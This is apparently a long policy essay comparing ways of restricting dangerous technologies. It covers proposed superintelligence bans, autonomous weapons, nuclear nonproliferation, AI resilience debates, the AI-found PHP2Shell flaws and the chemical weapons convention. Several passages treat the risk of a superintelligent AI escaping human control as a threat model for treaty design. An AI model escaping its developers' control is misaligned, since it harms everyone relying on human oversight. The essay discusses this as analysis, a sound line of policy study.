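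Perhaps the best reply to the one-holder argument is that a ban wouldn't reliably reduce the number of developers to zero. Cautious developers would obey it, and anyone who built a superintelligence in secret would probably be less careful. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building a superintelligence themselves. Enforcement could also be dangerous. The draft treaty in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations, as a last resort, against facilities developing superintelligence. If the facility belonged to a nuclear-armed state, such an operation could start a nuclear war.

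These are serious drawbacks, but they don't show that tolerating a few developers would be safer. A secret project would have to find chips and researchers while intelligence agencies looked for it, so it might take much longer than an open one, or never succeed. The disagreement is mostly about q. Someone who thinks a careful company has a one in a million chance of losing control will see little reason for such a treaty, but someone who puts it at 10% or more will probably think the treaty is worth its drawbacks.

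### Taboos and markets

Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a total ban for a different reason. They expect that if some armies are allowed to have the weapons, everyone else will eventually get them too.

In *Making the Case* (2016), Human Rights Watch replied to critics who wanted to allow autonomous weapons only where they would endanger few civilians, such as in deserts or under the sea. Defenders of cluster munitions had also cited lone military targets in the desert, but armies with stocks of those weapons used them widely in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch expected armies to use autonomous weapons outside the permitted areas too. It also warned that once the weapons existed, repressive governments and armed groups might acquire them and alter any programming meant to restrain them.

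An absolute ban would be easier to enforce, because any use of the weapon would break it. Under a more permissive rule, monitors would have to investigate whether each attack complied. Human Rights Watch also expected a total ban to create a stronger stigma, which could influence even countries that never signed.

Stigma could keep a market small by discouraging suppliers. In 2016 Roger Carr, chairman of the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, called it "fundamentally wrong" to let machines decide whom to kill and pledged that his company would never allow it. If most manufacturers felt the same way, nobody would spend much on making the weapons cheaper, and there would be no surplus stock to leak onto the black market. This fits Simpson's view that supply explains the spread of the Kalashnikov.

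Russell, in his essay for Issues in Science and Technology, attributes part of the success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons to their moral simplicity. The chemical ban covers even the wartime use of irritant and anaesthetic chemicals that police in many countries may use, so an army doesn't have to decide which gases are cruel enough to be banned. He thinks a ban on small drones alone would lack this simplicity because it would permit other machines to decide whom to kill. Manufacturers competing to make cheaper and more agile weapons would also put constant pressure on the size limit, and he expected a black market as well.

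However, Russell's own precedent, the St Petersburg Declaration, weakens his argument, because he thinks it has roughly held even though larger exploding projectiles remained legal. A partial ban can apparently last if its limit is clear, and a projectile's weight is easier to check than whether a human approved an attack.

A taboo also works only on people who care about it. The Islamic State was very unlikely to give up its drones because other people found them repugnant. A strong taboo might keep factory-made weapons from such a group, but the group could still build its own. The ban that Human Rights Watch proposed would not cover civilian robots or remote-controlled drones, so the parts for a home-made autonomous weapon would stay on sale.

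Human Rights Watch wanted states to act before autonomous weapons entered their arsenals, as they did in 1995 when they banned blinding lasers that no army had yet deployed. It thought countries would be reluctant to give up a weapon they had invested in, especially if their competitors had it too. Trager later used much the same observation to argue against relying on a ban. The number of states supporting a ban rose from 14 in 2016 to 30 in 2022, but drones with some autonomy went on sale in the meantime, and the United States and Russia still oppose binding rules. The blinding-laser precedent is therefore less useful than it was in 2016.

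### Privileged holders

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep nuclear weapons and requires every other member to do without them. The five states also promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about his own treaty proposal, Scher describes part of the idea behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty as "keep the nuclear states with nukes", with civil nuclear power as compensation for everyone else.

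Critics say that the five have not kept this promise, and that the treaty has made a temporary inequality permanent. India never joined the treaty. It tested several nuclear weapons in 1998, and that year Jaswant Singh, who soon became its foreign minister, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which makes no exception for states that already have them, but the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the negotiations.

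Countries that lack a technology tend to favor prohibiting it more than countries that lead in it. Russell recalled in Issues in Science and Technology that when he warned a United Nations meeting about autonomous weapons in 2015, the Cuban, Pakistani and Venezuelan ambassadors welcomed his message, while the American and British delegations were displeased.

Unfair rules may also be unstable, because an excluded country can respond by building the technology itself. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable AI models, including a consumer version called Claude Fable 5. Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, wrote in *Has AI Governance Reached a Turning Point?* that other countries could build on American models that they might lose at any time, or use domestic and open-source models, largely Chinese,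 that were a step behind. He thought many might choose "AI sovereignty over serfdom". Every country that did so would add a supplier outside American control, so limiting access could increase the number of holders of the technology.

One reply is that an unfair arrangement can still last a long time. More than 80 years after the first nuclear explosion, only four states have nuclear weapons besides the five recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That is partly because enriching uranium is difficult, even for a country that resents the arrangement. This record is less reassuring for AI, because a country that wants its own model can start from one that someone else has published.

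Prohibition would also leave some governments with more power than others. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement overseen by an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China. Nobody would be allowed to build a superintelligence, but those two governments would have far more say than the rest over how the rules changed and what happened to violators. Froman called Miotti's proposed treaty "rather draconian".

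The fairness objection is stronger against nonproliferation than against the mass-market standard. A country may resent having fewer rights than its neighbour, but few people think it unfair that their army has missiles and they can't buy them. Governments could agree to keep drone swarms away from private buyers everywhere without deciding which armies may have them.

### Matching the standard to the danger

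The mass-market standard fits dangers that grow with the number of users. Each additional gang with explosive-carrying drones or fraudster with a convincing chatbot does limited harm, so a restriction that fails to stop a few of them can still prevent most of the damage.

The prohibition standard fits dangers that one developer can cause. If a single superintelligence could escape everyone's control, keeping such systems off the market would offer little protection. Aguirre makes a similar distinction within AI. He would prohibit a runaway to superintelligence, defined as precisely as possible, but would manage existing powerful general-purpose systems through liability, licensing and regulators, because they involve too many grey areas for a simple ban.

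One person who can engineer a pathogen might be enough to cause a catastrophe, but each additional person with that capability makes a catastrophe more likely. Restricting access is therefore well worth doing, even though the remaining risk may be unacceptable.

A ban on superintelligence would depend on keeping the means to build it off the mass market. Miotti thinks governments could enforce a ban today because nearly all advanced AI chips come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, which relies on machines from a single Dutch company, and because satellites can see large data centres. But he warns that better algorithms and hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years, and could eventually allow terrorists to build a superintelligence. Even a treaty that every government obeyed would no longer be enough to prevent superintelligence once the necessary computing power was cheap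 and widely available.

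## The case for letting capabilities spread and preparing for them

Supporters of prohibition object that the mass-market standard leaves dangerous capabilities in too many hands. Other researchers expect restrictions on AI to concentrate power in a few companies and governments, and then to stop working as the technology gets cheaper. They would rather prepare society for capabilities they think will spread anyway.

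### Who keeps the full model

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, replied to proposals to license the development of the most capable models. Because these models are general-purpose, he thinks nobody can guarantee that they are harmless, just as nobody can build a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat. On his account, the only way to prevent misuse is therefore to keep the model from the public and offer a restricted service, as structured access does. But the people who run the service still have the full model and can adapt it to any purpose. He argues that if AI becomes extremely powerful, groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.

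He also expected the arrangement to be unstable. Anyone who wanted to compete would try to steal the weights, bribe someone for them, or spend the roughly $100 million he thought it would cost to train a comparable model. Others would seek jobs at the AI companies or on the licensing board. The rich and the unscrupulous would get full access, while everyone else would get only the restricted service.

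This is a more serious problem for the mass-market standard than the complaint about privileged states. The owner of a powerful AI model might use it to win customers and to shape what people read, which an army can't do with its missiles. How much this matters depends on the gap between the full model and the public service. If several companies compete to sell almost everything their models can do, and refuse only requests such as those for help with pathogens, their customers lose fairly little. Publishing the weights wouldn't close the gap completely, because a company with a hundred thousand chips can do far more with the same weights than someone with a laptop.

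### Why a restriction might not last

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also oppose nonproliferation, but their view of AI is much less dramatic. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. It warns that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to the Austin ML Journal Club's summary (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor consider AI nonproliferation infeasible and likely counterproductive.

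*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI has no bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, since the main techniques are public and rivals can catch up with the leading models within months. It calls nonproliferation "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". If one technical breakthrough made training much cheaper, a society that had relied on nonproliferation would have no other protection.

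Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts more of the case for restriction. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that AI could make it much easier to hack infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that terrorists would try, and that current defences can't reliably stop them. She disagrees about what to do because the most advanced AI is easier to monitor than a fixed level of capability. A government can follow the most advanced AI by watching the largest computing clusters, which are few and expensive. But a terrorist needs only a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to engineer smallpox in a garage, and reaching any fixed level gets cheaper every year.

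Toner imagines a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. At first governments could monitor large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to monitor anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

Toner recommends using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, to prepare defences. During this time people know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, but most attackers can't do it yet. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by learning sooner that a capability is coming. Some AI companies already run trials to measure how much their models help people make bioweapons. Based on such evidence, Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had begun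 for models that help novices create known pathogens.

### How resilience is meant to work

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define resilience as society's capacity to adapt. They borrow a distinction from climate policy between cutting emissions and building flood defences. Restricting AI models is like cutting emissions, while adaptation, like flood defences, is meant to reduce the damage on the assumption that a capability will spread.

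Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from a capability to its damage into steps, and adaptation can intervene at three of them, through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick employees into revealing their passwords. A company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details (avoidance). It can make the emails less likely to work by training employees to recognise them (defence). It can also put misleading documents on its servers, so that a thief who gets in learns less of value (remedy). In the expected-harm formula, these measures reduce every quantity except the number of people with access.

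Preparation has to continue as AI changes. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses responses, carries them out, measures whether they worked and starts again.

Software patching is the most familiar example. A researcher finds a flaw in a program and reports it privately to the program's maintainers. They write a corrected version, often warn the largest users early, and then publish it. Each user has to install the correction, but once they do, even an attacker with an excellent AI model can't use that flaw against them. Publication also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, so anyone who is slow to install the correction may be in more danger than before.

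Screening orders for synthetic DNA works at a different step, when an attacker tries to get materials. Laboratories can send a DNA sequence to a company that manufactures it. A company that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of dangerous pathogens. If there is a match, an employee checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA before filling or refusing the order. Kapoor and Narayanan favour better screening because a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. Screening can stop an attacker whether the idea came from an AI model or a textbook.

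Screening has obvious gaps. An attacker can look for a company that doesn't screen, or print DNA on a benchtop machine. Howard acknowledges that securing all those machines would be a big job, but thinks it would be much smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers. A new sequence that resembles nothing on the list could also get through. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) suggests training defensive AI on examples of attacks, including malicious DNA designs, to flag suspicious activity.

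DNA screening is also a way of keeping something dangerous off the mass market, but it restricts the pathogen's DNA rather than the AI model, so a student can still ask the model about viruses. Part of the disagreement is therefore about which product to restrict.

### Defenders need the same model

Keeping nerve agents and landmines from the public does almost nothing to weaken the public's defences against them. A factory can make gas masks without nerve agent, except perhaps small amounts for testing, and a village can clear landmines without owning any. Flaw-finding AI is different, because a hospital that wants to fix its software has to look for the same flaws as a criminal who wants to break in. If the hospital can't use the AI, it may not find them first.

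Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, an earlier generation of such tools, which bombard a program with unusual inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download them, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human can match. They became core tools for defenders, who have the advantage of deeper access to the systems they test. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that in the internet's early years, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites and search engines, and that the balance between attackers and defenders was badly upset for a while.

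A hypothetical example shows why defenders' access matters. Suppose that criminals with a flaw-finding model make 100 attacks a year. 80% of attacks succeed if the targets lack the model, but only 20% do if the targets have already used it to fix their software. When everyone has the model, 20 attacks succeed. Now suppose that a restriction takes the model away from half of the criminals and all of the defenders. The number of attacks falls to 50, but 40 succeed, twice as many as before. The restriction would have to prevent more than 75 of the 100 attacks to reduce the number that succeed.

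If defenders kept the model while half of the criminals lost it, only ten attacks would succeed, fewer than under open release. This is the best argument for vetting users, but it holds only if the defenders who need the model get access. A bank's security team would presumably qualify, but a small-town clinic might never apply, or might have nobody who could use the model.

The comparison with weapons is therefore of limited use. We can learn from the history of a weapons treaty whether a restriction kept a market small, but not whether a similar restriction on AI would be worthwhile, because the AI restriction could also disarm defenders, which the weapons treaty didn't do.

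The argument is also much stronger for hacking than for biology. Masks, vaccine stockpiles and disease monitoring would help against an engineered virus even if the public had no access to an AI virologist. The specialists who need one are few enough to vet. Bernardi and colleagues warn that removing a model's knowledge of virology could hinder students and scientists. That would be a real loss, but it wouldn't leave most people defenceless.

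### The PHP patches of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers, under considerable pressure, released emergency patches for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on someone else's server. Defenders had found the flaws with AI.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the problem to 2024, when a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking other software. The small security team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree on a fix, so the work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation called "a structural failure".

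On July 30, 2026, the security company Calif began an audit funded by OpenAI. On August 11 it reported a way to take over servers through the flaw, and OpenAI reported the same underlying problem that day. Fixing it then became the foundation's top security priority. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that Calif used only generally available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

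The maintainers kept the details secret for about ten weeks while they wrote the patches and coordinated with large web hosts. Two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers leaked online. British and EU cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP.

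Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on October 17, four days before the patches. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity soon after the release, but the feared wave of hacked websites didn't come. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, attributes this to the coordinated secrecy and to luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. He suspects the early attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws independently.

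This is good evidence that defenders can use widely available AI to find serious flaws before criminals do much damage with them, but not that everyone needed access to the models. Calif, a professional security company working in an OpenAI-funded programme, would probably have passed any sensible vetting. The defence also depended on restricting information for ten weeks. If Calif had published its findings in August, attackers could have started exploiting the flaws before there was a fix to install.

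Many servers remained exposed after the release. The day before, the security company Modat counted 4.4 million PHP services reachable from the internet. About 79% of those whose version it could identify ran versions that PHP no longer supported and that had no official fix (Modat, *Leaked Critical PHP Vulnerabilities*, 2026). In November, PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix (Arghire, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

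### What preparation can't do quickly

The owners of those old servers are a problem for anyone who relies on resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended and will be at real risk. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing there, but admit that the US government has a poor record on such work. Restricting a model may take one order to a few companies, whereas preparing for its spread can require thousands of organisations to act. Bernardi and colleagues note that reducing smoking took decades after people understood the harm.

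Some harms have no cheap defence. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to restrict AI capabilities in biology because cures come slowly. Toner's list of preparations includes broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiles of protective equipment, which governments would have to fund long before an outbreak. She says that if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

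### The price of delay

Most people on both sides want some delay. Toner likes the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before openly available equivalents appear. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages to give society more time. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release could help defenders prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. The main exception is Howard, who calls the whole attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective".

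Toner criticises Hendrycks and colleagues for wanting to stop the spread of dangerous AI capabilities indefinitely, though they also write that nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution. When she presses other supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two, which isn't far from her own view.

They disagree about how much restriction it justifies. A company can hold back a model for six months without any new law. Keeping the same capability scarce for ten years could require governments to license models, ban the publication of some weights and perhaps restrict where researchers can travel. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each step would lead to the next. They recall that the US government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions,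 and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Someone who expects an AI-designed pandemic may still think even ten years of licensing is justified.

The value of a delay also depends on how defenders use it. PHP's developers had their first clue in 2024, but the fix became urgent only when Calif showed that the flaw was exploitable. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and money. Hiring more people would probably help such a team more than another year would.

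## Whether the chemical weapons ban kept poison gas off the market

Restricting nerve gas doesn't disarm defenders the way restricting flaw-finding AI might. Chemical weapons are also the best historical case for the mass-market standard. During the First World War, armies fired 66 million shells containing 21 different toxic agents, according to Scharre and Lamberth. A century later, no company openly sells such shells. It is less clear how much of this is due to the treaty banning them.

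### How the convention works

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but let states make and store it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, also bans developing, producing, holding and transferring chemical weapons, and requires members to destroy any they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they do. In 2025 it had 193 member states. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed the convention, and Israel had signed but not ratified it.

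The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of banned poisons, because industry needs many toxic chemicals and a government could invent a poison that isn't on the list. This rule is known as the general-purpose criterion. As WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains, any chemical intended for use as a chemical weapon counts as one, whether or not the convention lists it. For example, a waterworks can legally use chlorine that would be banned in a bomb.

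In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin from a South American frog. Chemists once studied the toxin as a possible painkiller. The head of the OPCW replied that any toxic chemical used to kill someone is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

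Inspectors can't watch every chemical, so the convention lists the ones that matter most in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as nerve agents. A member country may keep up to one tonne of them in total for research, medicine and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Companies that handle more than a set amount must report it to their government, which sends a declaration to the OPCW every year. Many plants that make unlisted chemicals must also report, because they could switch to making weapons.

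Inspectors then visit some of these plants to check the declarations. The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events. In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at plants in the unlisted category. The society counted more than 5,000 declared industrial sites in 2014. At 200 inspections a year, the average site would be inspected about once every 25 years, though the OPCW visits plants with the most dangerous chemicals more often.

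A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere in the other's territory. The accused country can't refuse, and the OPCW's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser would presumably be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and might face a retaliatory request.

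The convention also limits trade with countries that haven't joined. Members can't sell them chemicals from Schedule 1 or, since 2000, from Schedule 2. A non-member that wants a Schedule 3 chemical must certify that it is for peaceful use. The chemical industry in a country that stays outside the convention therefore loses some ordinary business.

Eight members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The last of it, in a sarin rocket in Kentucky, had been destroyed by July 7, 2023. Members had also closed all 97 of their declared weapons plants by the end of 2018, destroying 74 and converting 23 to peaceful uses (OPCW, 2019). Japan has not finished destroying the weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War. By January 2026 it had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items.

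### What Iraq could buy in the 1980s

All of this came too late to stop Iraq from carrying out the largest use of gas since the First World War. Iraq declared that it used 1,800 tons of mustard gas, 600 tons of sarin and 140 tons of tabun between 1983 and 1988, according to the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us*. The targets included Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians.

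Iraq could not have done this with its own industry, which in the early 1980s couldn't make the processing equipment or the precursors (the chemicals used to make an agent). United Nations (2006), a report by UN weapons inspectors, describes how Iraq disguised the programme as a state pesticide enterprise to hire foreign contractors and buy from foreign suppliers.

The purchases were fairly simple because no international controls applied to exports of dual-use chemicals until the mid-1980s. An earlier report from the inspectors, United Nations (2005), found that about 80 branches of foreign banks handled transactions for Iraq's weapons programmes and that dozens of shipping companies moved the goods. Some but not all suppliers knew what their products were for.

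The Christian Science Monitor's *The trail to Samarra*, a 1988 investigation, traced some of the companies. They included small specialist suppliers, trading firms that had since gone out of business, and at least one subsidiary of a major American corporation. The companies all said they had no way of knowing that Iraq wanted to make weapons. This may sometimes have been true, because a pesticide factory needs only minor changes to produce nerve gas, and an ingredient of ballpoint ink can also be used in a chemical weapon.

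Iraq also had help that no company sold. Egyptian scientists, whose country had used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, advised their Iraqi counterparts, and many of Iraq's specialists had earned doctorates at a military academy in Moscow. On the market indicators, Iraq had many suppliers and could buy openly, but it still needed a lot of skill.

In 1985, after a UN investigation had confirmed that Iraq was using gas, Australia invited other exporting countries to coordinate their controls. The Australia Group now includes more than 40 governments. It has no treaty and no inspectors. Its members agree to require export licences for the same list of precursors and production equipment, and tell each other when they refuse a sale. A member is supposed to consult the one that refused before approving the same sale. This makes it harder for a buyer to go to the next seller, as the Islamic State did with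 drone parts.

Iraq found it much harder to buy these goods in the 1990s. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, reported that UN inspectors had destroyed Iraq's production capability and precursors by 1994. Iraq built a network for evading sanctions and obtained laboratory equipment and some chemicals, but the team found no evidence that it had obtained precursors in bulk.

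This is good evidence that governments can cut off a supply of precursors, but not that export licences alone can. Iraq in the 1990s had lost a war and was under comprehensive sanctions, and inspectors had tagged its dual-use equipment. Iran is a better test of ordinary controls. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Chemical Weapon-Related Efforts*, which relies largely on American sanctions records since the late 1990s, lists entities in China, India and Russia among Iran's main foreign suppliers of precursors and expertise. China and Russia don't belong to the Australia Group, and India joined only in 2018.

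### Attacks since 1994

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the main example of a private group making a nerve agent and killing people with it. It released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Eight people died in Matsumoto and 14 in Tokyo, counting two who died of their injuries many years later, and thousands more needed treatment. The convention wasn't yet in force, so the attacks are little evidence of how well it works. They do show what a private group needed. Aum had trained chemists, front companies to buy supplies, a purpose-built plant and, by most estimates, a budget in the tens of millions of dollars.

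The Islamic State made its own mustard gas and fired it at towns in Syria and Iraq in 2015 and 2016. An attack on the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu in March 2016 killed at least one child and injured hundreds of people. These attacks came long after the convention took effect, but the group controlled a large city with a university and chemical supplies, which few private groups do.

Syria is the convention's worst failure. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. Syria joined the convention the next month, under threat of American air strikes, and handed over its declared chemicals for destruction in 2014. But it kept using gas. A sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017 killed more than 80 people, and chlorine killed 43 in Douma a year later. According to the Syrian rights group SNHR, OPCW investigators have attributed six attacks to Bashar al-Assad's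 government.

After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, inspectors learned much more about what he had hidden. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, but the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists more than 100 others that may have been involved. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were the type that hit Ghouta, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW confirmed in August that 42 of the bombs had been destroyed.

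Under the mass-market standard, a hidden stockpile matters if other people can get the weapons. The OPCW considered this an acute risk in Syria, and Israel bombed chemical weapons sites there after Assad fell, so that the weapons wouldn't "fall into the hands of radicals". In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, which were possible chemical weapons, and found that someone had moved them without telling the inspectors. Syrian officials said that a local scrapyard had destroyed them. There is no public evidence that any of Assad's weapons reached a buyer.

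Other governments have used chemicals to kill particular people. In March 2018 Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. He, his daughter and a police officer survived, but Dawn Sturgess died that July after her partner found the discarded perfume bottle that held the poison. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a Novichok poisoning in 2020. Russia had by then finished destroying its declared stockpile, but an assassination takes only a small amount.

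In Ukraine, OPCW laboratories have several times found CS, a tear gas that the convention bans in war, in battlefield samples. Each side accuses the other of using chemical weapons, and the OPCW has no mandate to say who is responsible. Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that Russia was also using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The Dutch defence minister linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to chemical weapons. There are also allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war, but as of March 2026 no state had sent the OPCW a request with enough evidence for it to act on.

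### Is there a market?

The answer depends on the chemical, so it helps to score military agents and common industrial chemicals separately.

| Market indicator | Nerve agents and mustard gas | Chlorine |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | A few state programmes, no known commercial seller | Many ordinary manufacturers |
| Buyers | Almost none known; Aum and the Islamic State made their own | Very many, nearly all legitimate |
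| Price | No market price; Aum spent tens of millions of dollars | Low |
| Skill required | High | Low to release it, higher to kill many people |
| Openness of sale | None, and exporters need licences for important precursors | Mostly open |

By every indicator, nerve agents and mustard gas are off the mass market, but the prohibition has not been complete, because Syria and Russia kept some of these weapons and used them.

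The convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon, but chlorine has always been a mass-market product, and no treaty could change that while cities use it to clean their water. Fortunately, most attackers can't use it effectively. When insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to truck bombs in 2006 and 2007, the explosions caused most of the deaths.

The convention doesn't deserve all the credit for the left-hand column of the table. Private buyers couldn't order nerve gas in 1980 either, when producing and storing it was legal. Iraq bought ingredients and equipment on an open market, but no one was selling finished weapons to the public. The controls clearly made it harder for governments to acquire a chemical arsenal. It is harder to know whether they prevented a mass market, since none existed before them.

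Terrorists also have cheaper ways to kill. In April 1995, a month after the attack in Tokyo, a truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. The few men responsible had nothing like Aum's laboratories or money. Explosives would probably be more effective even for someone who could get the precursors for sarin, so the lack of a market for poison gas may be partly due to a lack of demand.

The inspections that support these controls may also become less frequent. The OPCW warned in March 2026 that rising costs and security problems might keep it from completing that year's industry inspections. By October the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026).

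### Did armies ever want gas?

A sceptic could say that the ban succeeded only because armies didn't want chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth make the best case for this by comparing them with nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are much more horrible, yet nearly every country has given up chemical weapons, while there is no sign of nuclear disarmament. They argue that this is because nuclear weapons are uniquely effective.

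Gas was disappointing as a weapon in the First World War. It killed about 90,000 people, less than 1% of the war's dead, and caused few deaths among troops with protective gear. In the Second World War, the British, Americans, Germans and Russians each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas but hardly used it in battle. Scharre and Lamberth think this was mainly because each side knew that gas would bring retaliation without changing the outcome. They don't think the 1925 treaty was decisive, though it helped by setting the same clear limit for everyone.

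They accept that gas has some military value. Even the threat of gas forces soldiers to wear masks, which make it harder to see, breathe and aim. If military value were all that mattered, they write, far more states would use gas. It is also much more effective against people who have no masks. Iraq told UN inspectors that its chemical weapons had achieved their main purpose and significantly affected the outcome of the war with Iran.

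The political scientist Richard Price gives more weight to morality in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Many new weapons, including submarines and bombers, seemed barbaric at first, but armies came to accept them. Price argues that gas was different partly because of historical accident. Diplomats at The Hague banned gas shells in 1899, before anyone had a useful one, so gas already had a special status when armies began to use it. Governments then came to treat avoiding gas as a mark of being civilised. In Price's account, gas was less useful partly because of the taboo, since an army that considers a weapon shameful won't spend much on learning to use it well.

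Iran's behaviour in the 1980s fits Price's account. Iran was suffering gas attacks, and the Geneva Protocol didn't stop it from building its own arsenal. According to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, "Little stood in its way to retaliate in kind." Yet Iran refrained in the early years of the war, reportedly because Ayatollah Khomeini objected, though it may also have lacked the means at first. Its restraint may not have lasted. Scharre and Lamberth write that both sides used gas extensively, while The Trench calls Iranian use a long-standing controversy.

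Both explanations predict that two well-equipped armies won't gas each other. Their predictions differ for wars in which gas would help one side, and the other side has no masks and can't retaliate. If armies decide by usefulness, those with this advantage should use gas regularly. If the taboo restrains them, most should refrain, and the rest should try to hide their use of it.

The known cases seem to suggest that governments' restraint depends more on how useful gas is than on the taboo against it. Italy (in Ethiopia), Egypt (in Yemen), Iraq and Syria all used gas against people who were poorly protected. But this list leaves out the many wars in which a government could have used gas and didn't. A fair test would start with all the wars in which one side was defenceless against gas and count how many involved it. Historians could also look at the reasons officers gave for rejecting gas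 in private, where they had no reason to sound virtuous. A new agent that made masks useless would be another test, because it would make gas more useful without changing the taboo.

The war in Ukraine doesn't settle the question. Tear gas can drive soldiers out of a trench, and armies have apparently used it in Ukraine despite the ban, as the usefulness explanation predicts. Nobody has shown that either army used nerve gas on the battlefield. If neither did, the reason could be the taboo, fear of how other countries would respond, or a belief that nerve gas wouldn't help much.

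For the mass-market standard, the fact that armies gave up gas matters more than their reasons. Aum and the Islamic State still wanted the weapon, but most governments had stopped making it, so there were few factories and, unlike with the Kalashnikov, little surplus to steal or resell. If the sceptic is right about those reasons, a similar treaty would be much harder to get for AI, because armies want it.

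### What carries over to AI

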